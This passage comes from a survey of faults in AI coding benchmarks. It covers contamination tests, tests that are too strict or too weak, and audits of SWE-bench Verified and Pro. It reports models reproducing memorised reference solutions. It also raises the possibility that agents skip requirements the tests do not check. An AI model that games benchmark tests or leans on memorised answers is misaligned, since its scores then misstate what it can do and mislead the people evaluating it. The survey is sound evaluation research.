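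score = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − s)

Here g is the average similarity between the five patches and the reference patch, d is how much the patches differ from each other, and s is how much their similarity to the reference varies. A score of 0.6 or more counts as contamination.

On two Django tasks, the model's five patches were identical and very close to the reference, with scores of 1.000 and 0.956. OpenAI used the same two tasks as examples for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The model also answered within six seconds and without any analysis, whereas it averaged about 18 seconds on the tasks that Song classed as genuine reasoning.

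But both fixes are tiny, and there may be only one natural way to write them. If Gemini recalled the username issue correctly, the issue itself contains the corrected pattern, so a model could copy it. Song's controls were tasks that fewer than half of the systems on public leaderboards had solved. Better controls would be equally small and easy fixes that the model could not have seen.

The formula also gives at least 0.5 to any five identical patches, even if they look nothing like the reference. One Astropy task scored 0.641 although its patches had a similarity of only 0.283 to the reference. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution, perhaps from a community discussion, but repeating an obvious but wrong answer would produce the same score.

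Song reports that the scores perfectly separate contaminated tasks from the rest, but the final groups depend on the scores. Song moved one task initially suspected of contamination to the clean group after it scored 0.509, and moved the Astropy task, which scored 0.641, to the contaminated group. With the original labels, the separation is not perfect. Song acknowledges that nine tasks and one model are too few to establish the threshold.

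*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan et al., 2026) compared successful patches with reference patches on its own benchmark. Its refactoring tasks, which ask an agent to reorganise code without changing what it does, come from merged pull requests, so their solutions are public. The similarity score is the number of added lines that both patches share, divided by the number of distinct lines that either patch adds. A model that reproduced the solutions from memory would often score close to 1.

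The average similarity score was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. Two equally long patches with a score of 0.51 share about two thirds of their lines, which is more than the third to a half that Raghavendra and colleagues report. This overlap need not mean copying, because refactoring often moves existing code, and independent solutions will contain the same moved lines. On tasks that ask for new tests, where there are more ways to write a good answer, the averages were only 0.08 to 0.11. The researchers found no clear sign of word-for-word recall, but they add that this doesn't prove the models had no memory of the solutions.

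This comparison lacks a measure of how similar independent solutions usually are. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi et al., 2026) comes close to providing one by comparing 13 models on the same 186 tasks. Each agent has to build a complete program from a written specification, starting with an empty folder and no network access. The tasks are based on public GitHub projects, so the researchers could calculate how much of each program also appears in the original by matching runs of 12 tokens.

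Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% overlap on 30 tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 25 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24. Their highest overlaps were about 98%. GPT-5.6 Sol never went above 15%, yet it solved 61.2% of the tasks, close to Fable 5's 65.3%. A correct program therefore doesn't have to resemble the original, and the specification can't explain the high overlaps, because every model received the same one. These results are strong evidence that some current models reproduce memorised code unprompted while solving tasks.

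Even so, the copied code did not reliably lead to success. The resolve rate on high-overlap tasks was 0.6 points lower than on other tasks for Claude Fable 5, but 9.6 points higher for Claude Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Claude Opus 4.8. Ding and colleagues did not adjust for difficulty, so memory may have helped more than these figures suggest if the memorised projects were harder.

### Checking a test against known training data

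Wu and colleagues checked their conclusions against the models' actual training data, which was not possible in any of the experiments above. They used three open models trained on The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. They first test whether the model trained on the repository, without testing it on the fix, and then check whether the repository contained the fix at the model's training cutoff.

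For the first step, they look for fragments that appear several times in the repository and contain a word that is rare elsewhere. They use a small language model to favour words that are hard to predict from the preceding code. The tested model receives the code up to that word and produces many continuations. A hit means that at least one continuation contains the word.

A single hit could be luck, so Wu and colleagues calculate how likely the total number of hits would be if the model had never seen the repository. If such a model scores a hit 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability of six or more hits in twenty attempts is about 1%. The researchers remove near-duplicates to make the attempts more independent.

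The second step uses only the project's public history. Wu and colleagues compare the fix with the last version of the code before the training cutoff. If the two are not clearly similar, the researchers put the later code into the old repository and run the benchmark's tests, because developers may have rewritten the fix in the meantime.

On Verified, this method identified 98% of the contaminated tasks for one of the models, StarCoder2, and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones. The first step wrongly flagged repositories mostly because new projects had copied code from older ones.

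This validation shows that the method can detect exposure, but a model may have read a fix once and remembered nothing useful. The method also assumes that a developer who trained on a repository used a recent copy and did not remove the benchmark's fixes. For commercial models, outsiders can't verify either assumption.

### What each result establishes

The tests answer different questions, so a model can pass one and fail another without any contradiction.

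| Test | A positive result supports | A negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the file | Knowledge of the project's layout, or of the task | Memory of the fix without its file path |
| Reproducing functions | Memory of the code's wording, and of the fix if the match is closer to the fixed version | Memory that the model expresses in different code |
| Prompting for recall | Memory of details that the prompt neither gave nor implied | Memory that other prompts would bring out |
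| Repeating the task | A strong preference for one answer, which may be remembered or obvious | Memory of part of the solution |
| Comparing patches | Copying, if independent solutions look different | A remembered fix that the model rewrote |
| Testing for the repository | Probable exposure to the repository and its fix | Exposure that left too little memory to detect |

Claude Opus 4.5 could quote the lines deleted by the fix for the Astropy task in OpenAI's examples. When Song gave the same task to Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote five different solutions, and none passed the tests in separate runs with the repository. The two models may remember different things, but knowing the old code is not enough to produce the fix.

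Memory can also help a model pass without making its patch resemble the reference patch. In the edit_only task, GPT-5.2 recalled the name of the parameter that the tests required. A model that recalls this name can write the rest of the patch itself, so a comparison with the reference patch might find little similarity, even though the patch would fail the hidden tests without the name. To find out how much such memories raise a score, researchers have to change what the model can recognise, for example by renaming the code in the repository, and see whether it solves fewer tasks.

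## When is a coding task underspecified?

The issue in the edit_only task did not state a name that the tests required, but every issue leaves something out. Most omissions are harmless because a competent developer can fill them in or any sensible choice passes the tests.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) separate harmless omissions from unfair ones by imagining several competent developers who work in the repository. Each has read the specification, but not the tests or the original fix, and writes a correct fix. If any of these fixes would not pass the fail-to-pass tests, the tests require something that neither the specification nor the existing code settles.

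Only reasonable fixes count when judging whether a task is underspecified. A competent developer must be able to write the fix from the specification, and it must solve the problem for the reported case and closely related inputs. Otherwise almost every task would be underspecified, since someone can always invent a bizarre program that solves the problem but fails a test.

The question is whether every reasonable patch in S is also in T. Wrong patches that pass the tests don't affect the answer, so a task can fully meet this condition and still have weak tests.

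### The four-point scale

Aggarwal and Hu have two language models judge whether each task is underspecified, using only the specification and the tests. Each model lists what the tests require of a fix, such as function names, values, orders and error messages. It marks each requirement as settled by the specification, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For every open requirement, it tries to describe a reasonable fix that would violate it. The model then scores the task from 1 to 4. The examples in the table are invented and come from the models' instructions.

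| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tests check what the specification describes, almost word for word | The issue says that clearing a queue leaves items behind. The test clears a queue and checks that it is empty. |
| 2 | The tests add only what a careful reader would infer | The issue says that a function rounds 2.5 to 2 instead of 3. The test also checks that it rounds −2.5 to −3. |
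| 3 | The tests check visible behaviour but accept only one of several valid choices | The issue asks for a clear error when a user picks an unknown export format. The test requires one exact message. |
| 4 | The tests check how the developer wrote the fix | The issue says that saving a user crashes if the name contains an emoji. The test skips the save function, calls a private helper and expects a question mark in place of the emoji. |

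A score of 1 or 2 means that every reasonable fix passes the tests, while a 3 or 4 means that some reasonable fix fails. A single strict check is enough for a 3 or 4, because a patch has to pass all the tests.

The border between a 2 and a 3 is a matter of judgement, as the rounding example shows. Aggarwal and Hu treat −3 as the only sensible result of rounding −2.5. But always rounding halves up is also a common convention, and it gives −2, so the example arguably deserves a 3.

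*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) describes a real task that resembles the example for 3, astropy-13033. SWE-bench names each task after its project and pull request number. The issue is a request for an error message that tells the user which required columns are missing from a table. The test accepts only the original developer's exact wording, so an equally helpful message worded differently fails.

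### One mismatch, two descriptions

Aggarwal and Hu call such tests overspecified, while others call the task underspecified. Both terms often describe the same mismatch, as in scikit-learn-14520.

A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that one of its text-processing classes accepts a parameter called copy and then ignores it. The issue links to the relevant lines and asks whether the user has missed something. An obvious fix is to make the parameter work, but the project decided to deprecate it, warning users that it will disappear in a later version. The hidden test uses the parameter and requires a deprecation warning with exact wording, which has three clauses and includes two version numbers. According to OpenAI, the contributors settled on this wording only after a discussion in the pull request, which the agent can't see.

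A developer who makes the parameter work therefore fails. So does one who guesses that the project wants a warning but words it differently.

The fault could lie with the issue, which omits the decision to deprecate, or with the test, which accepts only one remedy and one warning text. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, the guide for the developers who reviewed SWE-bench in 2024, faults both, because it rates the issue and the tests separately. It uses scikit-learn-14520 as an example of a 2 for the issue's clarity and of a 3, the worst grade, for the tests. Someone repairing the task could add the warning and its text to the specification, or loosen the test.

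OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified called tests "narrow" if they enforce implementation details and "wide" if they check functionality missing from the task description. Its July audit of SWE-Bench Pro renamed these categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The new term for wide tests places the fault in the specification rather than the tests, although the mismatch between the two is the same.

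Even with a fixed set of labels, people classify the same task differently. In the July audit, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and they were more likely than OpenAI's auditing agents to give a task several labels. The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' labels in 74% of cases.

### Telling the faults apart

Because the labels overlap, it helps to ask what someone would have to change to make the task fair.

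In pylint-4551, the test is the sensible thing to change. Pylint checks Python code and includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue asks for these diagrams to show the types that programmers have declared, and it gives a sample class and the kind of output the user wants. The original developer put part of the solution in a new function called get_annotation, which the test file imports by name. If a patch has no function with that name, Python stops with an error at the import line, before running any of the tests in the file.

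A patch that draws perfect diagrams can therefore get the same grade as no patch. SWE-bench had a filter for missing names, but it didn't catch this task. Adding the name to the specification would fix the task, but no user of pyreverse cares what the function is called. The flaw is more clearly described as an overly strict test, which is a 4 by the wording of the scale.

The specification for django-16667 omits a decision needed to pass the hidden test. Django's SelectDateWidget lets a website visitor choose a date from three menus. Slak reported in *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError* that a visitor can crash the page by sending an enormous year, such as 1234567821345678, because Python can't store such a date. The report is thorough and includes code that reproduces the crash, the resulting error and the faulty line. However, it doesn't specify what the widget should return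 instead of crashing, and the hidden test requires the string "0-0-0".

Nothing in the report suggests that string, and the existing code suggests a different result. Aggarwal and Hu note that for other invalid dates the widget already returns the values the visitor submitted. A developer who follows this pattern stops the crash but fails the test. One sentence in the specification would make the task fair, so it is natural to call the problem a "missing requirement", but "overly strict test" would be just as accurate, since a looser test could accept both results.

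The specification for sympy-18199 is complete for the problem it describes, but the tests cover other work as well. SymPy's function nthroot_mod looks for whole numbers x that satisfy

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p),

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a exactly, then x = 0 is a solution, and the issue reports that the function misses it. Its example has a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, where both 0⁵ and 17 × 17 leave a remainder of 0.

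An agent can easily add the missing solution. But the original pull request fixed three issues and also made the function work when p is not prime. The benchmark gives the agent only one of the three issues and runs the tests for all of them. OpenAI saw models implement the described fix correctly and fail on the rest. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in sphinx-10614, where the pull request also closes three issues and the specification contains only one.

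Unmentioned work differs from a missing requirement because it could have been a task of its own. Deciding what SelectDateWidget returns is part of fixing the crash, whereas support for non-prime numbers is a separate feature. The distinction is less clear in django-13794, where the issue is that a template filter should join an ordinary string to a "lazy" one, whose value Django computes only when needed. One test checks that two lazy integers can be added together, so a fix inside the filter fails even though it meets every requirement in the issue.

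Sometimes the specification contradicts the tests. According to the issue behind pylint-4661, Pylint should stop keeping data in its own folder in the user's home directory and follow a standard that puts such data under .local/share. The test instead requires the directory for temporary cache files. Aggarwal and Hu examined the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, and none solved this task. A contradiction is worse than an omission because an agent that reads the issue carefully is more likely to fail.

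Wang and colleagues describe cases in which the maintainers, while discussing an issue after a user had posted it, agreed to change the expected behaviour. The tests check for the new behaviour, but the agent receives the original request, so the two contradict each other.

Agents fail both hard tasks and unfair ones, so a task that is merely difficult can look faulty. To separate the two, OpenAI's 2024 guide distinguished what a solution should do from how to write it. Reviewers estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. If an issue was too vague to solve, they had to assume that someone had clarified what the solution should do, but not how to write it.

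Aggarwal and Hu flag a task when both of their models give it a 3 or 4. They flagged 26 of the 194 Verified tasks that reviewers estimated would take less than 15 minutes, and did not flag 19 of the 45 estimated to take more than an hour. On average, the top 30 submissions solved 41% of the flagged quick tasks but 68% of the unflagged long ones. Unfair tests can therefore make a quick fix harder to pass than a fairly tested task that takes over an hour. Longer tasks are flagged more often, possibly because a larger change has more details for the tests to enforce.

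### Three hard cases for the definition

Some details are missing from the issue but present in the repository. If every function in a module raises the same type of error for bad input, a test can fairly require that type even when the issue only says "raise an error". In July, OpenAI gave its auditing agents access to the repository because nearby code can often resolve an ambiguity.

A repository's conventions can also be evidence that a test is unfair. The task in django-11790 is to make a login form's username field include its maximum length in the page's HTML again. The test requires the program to store the length as the number 255. A patch that stores it as the text "255", as one of Django's own field classes does, produces identical HTML but fails the test. Aggarwal and Hu's models can't see the repository, so they can miss conventions of both kinds. Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge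 that this can lead the models to flag fair tasks and overlook unfair ones.

A different problem arises when nearly every agent guesses an unstated detail correctly. Aggarwal and Hu tested their models on 94 tasks that human reviewers had rated as fine and that at least 90% of the top submissions solved. The models flagged four of them for unstated details, such as the order of a list after removing duplicates or the shape of an array. These flags can be right even though agents rarely fail, because under Aggarwal and Hu's rules a task deserves a 3 or 4 if the tests reject one reasonable alternative, however few developers would choose it.

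Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, let the majority decide instead. They write extra tests for requirements that a benchmark's own tests leave unchecked, and run them on patches that have already passed. A model "skips" a requirement if most of its passing patches for the task fail the extra test. For a requirement q that the specification implies but does not state, they calculate

ρ(q) = (models that skip q) / (models with at least one passing patch).

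If ρ(q) is at most 1/2, they conclude that a reader can infer the requirement. If it is higher, they blame the specification.

Yao and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this vote. Models may identify a requirement but not implement it, because untested behaviour earns no credit, or they may all misread the specification in the same way. On older public tasks, models might also agree because they remember the original fix. Even when the majority reflects how the models read the specification, a correct fix from the minority is still correct. The vote is better for estimating how much harm an omission does than for testing whether the omission is unfair.

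Yao and colleagues also use "underspecified" in a different sense. They call a specification underspecified if the task's author intends some unstated behaviour that a reader can't infer, and they assume that the benchmark's tests never check that behaviour. In one of their examples, a program has to write its output to a file that the user names. The reference solution also handles file names that contain a colon, but the instructions don't make clear that this is necessary and no test checks it, so an agent that overlooks colons still passes. When the concern is that agents are wrongly failed, a task is underspecified only if its tests do check unstated behaviour that a reader can't infer.

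The remaining hard case is a detail that a developer would settle by asking. In its 2024 guide, OpenAI told reviewers to imagine an engineer who has the whole codebase but can't ask for clarification. By that standard, a detail is underspecified if the engineer would need to ask about it.

Wang and colleagues count an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer asked for the missing information, so that the criterion depends less on a reviewer's imagination. In sympy-20916, for example, the issue describes badly formatted output, and a maintainer had to ask for the code that produced it. They argue that if an expert on the project couldn't understand the issue without help, a language model would probably struggle too.

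A question from a maintainer is good evidence that something was missing from an issue, but the lack of one proves little. *Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd* (2025), a study of feature requests in open-source projects, found that in 39 of 50 issues, developers did not ask about defects in the wording. Django's maintainer also asked no questions and thanked Slak for the report. Even if something is missing, the task is fair when the tests accept every reasonable answer to the question, because the agent can pick any of them.

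### Why mined tasks are prone to the fault

An issue usually starts a conversation, and important details may come in later comments. *Automatic Assistance to Reduce Information Overload during Software Issue Report Understanding* (2026) describes an issue with 155 comments in OpenJ9, a system for running Java programs. The steps to reproduce the bug, suggestions for investigating it and the final solution are spread through the thread. A short first post works well within a project because a confused colleague can ask a question, but a benchmark that supplies only that post leaves out the rest of the discussion.

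In other cases there was little discussion because the person who reported the problem also fixed it. Slak attached a patch to the report about SelectDateWidget, and the maintainer then assigned the fix to Slak. Slak had already decided what the widget should return and was the only person who needed to know, so nobody had to write it down.

A developer who has just written get_annotation has good reason to test it directly. This does no harm inside the project, where the test runs against only one implementation and anyone who later renames the function can update the test at the same time. But a benchmark runs the same test against patches from many agents, none of which can see or change it.

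Mining introduces its own errors when it matches issues with pull requests, because the matching works only if each pull request solves exactly the problem in its linked issue. According to Wang and colleagues, developers often combine several fixes in one pull request, finish an earlier incomplete fix or leave part of the work for later. The link can also be wrong. In DVC, a data versioning tool, pull request 4872 refers to issue 4796 but fixes issue 4504. A task built from that link would give the agent issue 4796 and then test whether it had fixed issue 4504.

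People who write tasks from scratch also leave out things they take for granted. In DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 such tasks, Yao and colleagues found 29 in which most models skipped a requirement that the instructions never stated. The tests didn't check these requirements, so no agent lost marks for skipping them. Task writers can't foresee every gap in their instructions, but they can write tests that accept any reasonable way of filling it.

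## How common are faulty tasks, and which way do they move scores?

Published estimates of the share of faulty tasks range from 23% to 68%. Averaging them would not be meaningful because the auditors looked at different sets of tasks, counted different faults and required different amounts of agreement. Tests that reject correct patches make agents' scores too low, while tests that accept wrong patches make them too high. Many benchmarks contain both kinds of test, so the overall effect on scores is not obvious.

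### The 2024 screening

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI worked with 93 developers who reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them as an entrance test for the reviewers. Three developers then graded each task separately on the scale from 0 to 3, and OpenAI disqualified the task if any of the three gave a 2 or 3 for either the issue or the tests.

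In 38.3% of the tasks, at least one reviewer found the issue vague, and in 61.1%, at least one thought the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, including some with other major problems. The first two shares add up to 99.4%, which is 31.1 points more than the share removed, so at least 31.1% of the tasks must have drawn both objections. That is at least four in five of the tasks whose issue a reviewer found vague.

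Counting the most severe of the three reviewers' grades raises these figures. If every task were fine but each reviewer wrongly objected to one in ten, independently of the others, all three would approve a task with probability 0.9³, or 73%, so the screening would remove 27% of the tasks. OpenAI says its filter was probably too strict, which it accepted in order to be more confident in the roughly 540 tasks that passed, from which it took 500.

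GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the rise, but scores also went up among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. The two scores suggest that the removed tasks were not all impossible. If Verified is typical of the 31.7% of tasks that passed the screening, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of those that failed it:

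0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × 8% ≈ 16%

That is about a quarter of its success rate on the approved tasks.

### The tasks that o3 failed

In February 2026, OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks from Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced implementation details, and in 26 they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. The other 7 had various problems.

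Unfair tests cause failures, so a sample of failures will contain a higher share of unfair tests than the benchmark as a whole. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point about the audit in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, a review of how researchers validate patches. They consider the audit good evidence of what goes wrong in such tasks, but say that an estimate for all of Verified would need a representative sample.

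The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of Verified. This is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. The o3 model regularly solved those, so their tests accept at least one solution, but they may still reject other correct ones.

Even the minimum of 82 faulty tasks matters for scores near the top of the scale. If nobody could solve those tasks without luck or inside knowledge, an agent that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

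### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's July 2026 audit began with all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. These then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

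Most of the difference comes from weak tests, which OpenAI counted as a fault in this audit. Weak tests were the problem engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Without these tasks, the totals are 24.7% for the engineers and 23.3% for the agents, so the two reviews produced nearly equal counts of tasks that are unfair to the agent being tested.

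The two reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own opinions. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both totals leave out any faults the filter missed.

### Judging every task

Aggarwal and Hu avoided the sampling problem by using two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to rate every task in Verified and in the public part of Pro. They flagged a task if both models rated it 3 or 4 on the four-point scale, meaning that its tests would reject some reasonable fix.

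To measure how often the models are right, Aggarwal and Hu needed tasks already known to be faulty or sound. The faulty ones were tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified because all three reviewers objected to the tests, and Pro tasks that another team had repaired because the tests were too narrow. The sound ones were Verified tasks that all three reviewers had approved and that nearly all the top submissions had solved, with patches that differed from one another.

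They developed the models' instructions on 40% of these tasks and then scored the remaining 206 once. When both models had to agree, they flagged 89% of the faulty tasks and 4% of the sound ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the sound tasks. The pair caught 97% of the faulty tasks from SWE-bench but only 78% of those from Pro, where the longer specifications settle more details.

These are all clear cases, because either every reviewer agreed about the task or experts had chosen it for repair. Nobody has measured how well the models do on borderline tasks, where they would probably make more mistakes.

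Across the whole benchmarks, the models flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%). One can correct the Verified figure for the known error rates. If p is the true share of faulty tasks, the models should flag

0.89p + 0.04(1 − p)

of the benchmark. Setting this equal to 0.234 gives a p of about 0.23, so the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. But the 4% comes from only 94 sound tasks, and its 95% confidence interval extends to 10%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, p would be about 17%. For Pro, no such correction is possible, because there is no comparable set of tasks that are known to be sound.

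| Audit | Tasks covered | Who had to object | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 1,699 random SWE-bench tasks | Any one of three developers | 68.3% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 Verified tasks that o3 often failed | Engineers, confirmed by a second team | 59.4% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 public Pro tasks, 286 of them in detail | Agents and a researcher | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | The same tasks | Engineers, five per task | 34.1% |
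| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 Verified tasks | Both of two language models | 23% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 public Pro tasks | Both of two language models | 35% |

The 68.3% figure describes the benchmark before the screening, and the 23% figure describes it after. One reason so many faulty tasks remained, even though one objection was enough to remove a task, is that OpenAI kept tasks with a grade of 1, meaning a minor flaw, whereas Aggarwal and Hu flag a task if a single reasonable fix would fail. Of their 117 flagged tasks, 78 received a 3 and only 39 received the more serious 4.

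Aggarwal and Hu flagged more tasks on Pro than OpenAI did, although they looked only for tests that reject correct work. Their judges, unlike OpenAI's agents, could not read the repository, so some of the extra flags may be false alarms. Others may be faults that OpenAI's filter missed.

The top 30 submissions to Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Unfair tests would produce such a gap, but it would also appear if the models tended to flag hard tasks. Estimated difficulty explains only part of the gap, because agents did more than 50 percentage points worse on the flagged tasks at every difficulty level.

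### Grading failed patches again

If a flagged test is unfair, some of the patches it rejected should be correct. Aggarwal and Hu looked for such patches by loosening the tests. They took the top 30 submissions' patches for flagged tasks and kept those that failed at least one fail-to-pass test but passed every pass-to-pass test, which gave them 2,186 patches for 108 tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests, with instructions to loosen only what the specification leaves open. Each edited test had to fail on the unfixed code and pass on both the reference patch and the agents' patches that had originally passed. The model produced valid tests for 93 tasks and declined to change the other 15. With the relaxed tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed.

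Loosening a test lets more patches through even if the test was fair. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. On these tasks, 120 of the 417 patches that had failed (29%) now passed, and five tasks accounted for 96 of them. Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few patches from each of the five. In four tasks, these patches were wrong because they fixed the case in the issue but missed a related case that the deleted requirement had covered.

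In another version of the experiment, the model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not see the judges' findings and decided for itself whether a test needed loosening. It loosened no tests in the 79 control tasks, so none of their patches passed, compared with 49% of patches on the flagged tasks. This contrast is weaker evidence than it appears because Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges, so it was partly repeating its own verdict.

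A patch that passes only the relaxed test failed because of something the model removed. Someone still has to decide whether that requirement was fair, and the answer is easier for some tasks than for others:

- In django-11790, the login form task, 22 of 23 patches pass once the test checks the HTML instead of how the program stores the length. The original test was clearly too strict.
- In django-12308, Django's admin pages should display JSON data as valid JSON. The original test also included a dictionary that can't be stored as JSON, and required the page to show it in Python's notation. All 20 patches pass without that case. One of them follows the fix proposed in the issue and crashes on the odd dictionary, which arguably doesn't matter because such data should never reach the page.
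- In pylint-4661, where the original test contradicts the issue, all 30 patches pass. But the relaxed test accepts almost any absolute path that contains the name "pylint". It would pass a patch that stores the data in /tmp/pylint, which the issue does not support.

If all 1,331 patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks. The median gain is 45 tasks, or 9 percentage points, and 28 of the submissions would change rank. The same calculation on the control tasks adds only 2 to 6 tasks per submission. Aggarwal and Hu treat the gains as an upper bound on the credit that submissions lose because of strict tests. The bound applies only to the tasks they flagged, and their judges will have missed others.

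### Tests that accept wrong patches

Proving that a task's tests are too weak is easier than proving that they are too strict, because one wrong patch that passes is enough. Researchers therefore start with patches that passed and look for mistakes in them.

Aleithan and colleagues examined by hand the 251 successful patches by SWE-agent with GPT-4 and attributed the success of 78 (31.08%) to weak tests. Of these 78, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the reference patch. The share was 22% among the agent's 112 successes in SWE-bench Verified.

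These figures are probably too high, because the reviewers relied heavily on comparison with the reference patch, and a fix in a different file can still work. One patch they cite as incorrect looks correct. The task was to let programmers go through a Django set in reverse order. Aleithan and colleagues object that the agent's patch reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the reference patch reverses the whole dictionary. But in Python, reversing a dictionary gives its keys in reverse order, so the two should produce the same result.

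*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests and ran them on both the agents' patches and the reference patches. Two of the researchers examined each case where the results differed. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. In one of these tasks, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn should handle missing values in x and y. In the original test, x and y are missing from the same rows. An agent's patch passed this test but failed with an error when only x had missing values.

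They also found a fault in the grading software, which reads the results from a text log and misread the names of tests whose entries ran over two lines. Correcting it turned 79 passes on Verified into failures, compared with the 92 that the new tests exposed. Together, the two corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on Verified and 18 of the 44 on Lite. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent fell from 55% to 53.6%, and a competitor, devlo, fell from 54.2% to the same score.

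Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 successful patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss code that a patch breaks elsewhere in the project. When the researchers ran all the project's test files, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed tests that the reference patch passed.

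They then used a language model to write tests on which an agent's patch and the reference patch give different results. This succeeded for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A different result does not necessarily mean the agent's patch is wrong, so they inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They found 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for a SymPy bug that raised a false error about imaginary coordinates. The patch skipped the check in the situation described in the issue, so it also let through coordinates that really were imaginary. The 51 undecided patches involved behavior that the specification left undefined. For example, one matplotlib issue requires that figures can be saved and loaded without a crash, but doesn't specify whether a loaded figure should have its canvas, the object it is drawn on. The agent's patch leaves the loaded figure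 without its canvas, while the reference patch keeps the canvas available.

Underspecification thus limits how accurately anyone can measure the effect of weak tests. In the sample of 77, the share of wrong patches could be as low as 29%, if all the undecided ones are correct, or as high as 95%, if none are. Wang, Pradel and Liu counted only the 22 patches that were certainly wrong. Applying that rate to all 260 differing patches gives about 74 wrong ones. Another 23 patches outside the 260 failed the project's own tests. The total is about 97 of the 877 patches, or 11%, and counting them as correct raises the three agents' scores by a little over 6 points on average.

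The highest recent estimate comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*. They took 11,041 successful patches from the top 30 submissions to Verified and had GPT-5 strengthen the tests. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the parts of the program that the reference patch affects. It then invented wrong patches that still passed and wrote tests to catch them.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78%. The average resolve rate fell by 14.56 points, and all 30 submissions changed rank. The leader dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and finished fifth. When the researchers ran the tests from *UTBoost* on the same patches, only 105 failed, so the number of wrong patches found depends heavily on how thorough the tests are.

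But stricter tests can also reject correct patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 of them enforced details of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before reporting the main results. Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%, and the average loss to 11.22 points. Nearly a quarter of the rejections therefore came from tasks whose tests had needed correcting.

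Their main example shows how difficult the decision can be. In django-10973, Django should pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Such variables can hold only text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test uses a text password, but the new one also tries other types, such as numbers, and 25 patches fail it because they lack the conversion. A careful developer might well add the conversion, but the issue, as the researchers summarise it, doesn't require it. Whether the new test is fair depends on whether a fix without the conversion counts as reasonable.

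The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. They classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, and divided the rest among smaller categories. They had no category for correct patches, so the results can't show how many patches were wrongly rejected.

Harder benchmarks do not necessarily have stronger tests. On a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the same method lowered scores by 16.46 points on average, slightly more than on Verified. Writing tasks from scratch does not remove the problem either. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic graders, reports that on 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, the reference patch still gets full marks after one block of its changes is removed. The tests evidently don't check that block, although the specification may not always require it.

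### Both errors at once

Strict and weak tests push the score in opposite directions. Let c be the share of an agent's patches that are correct, r the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and a the share of wrong patches that they accept. Then

score = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

In a hypothetical example, an agent submits patches for 100 tasks, and 80 are correct. The tests reject 15% of the correct patches, which leaves 68 passes. They accept 10% of the 20 wrong patches, which adds 2. The agent scores 70%, although it solved 80% of the tasks.

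The score alone can't reveal this, because many other combinations also give 70%. The numbers in this table are invented too.

| Correct patches | Correct ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
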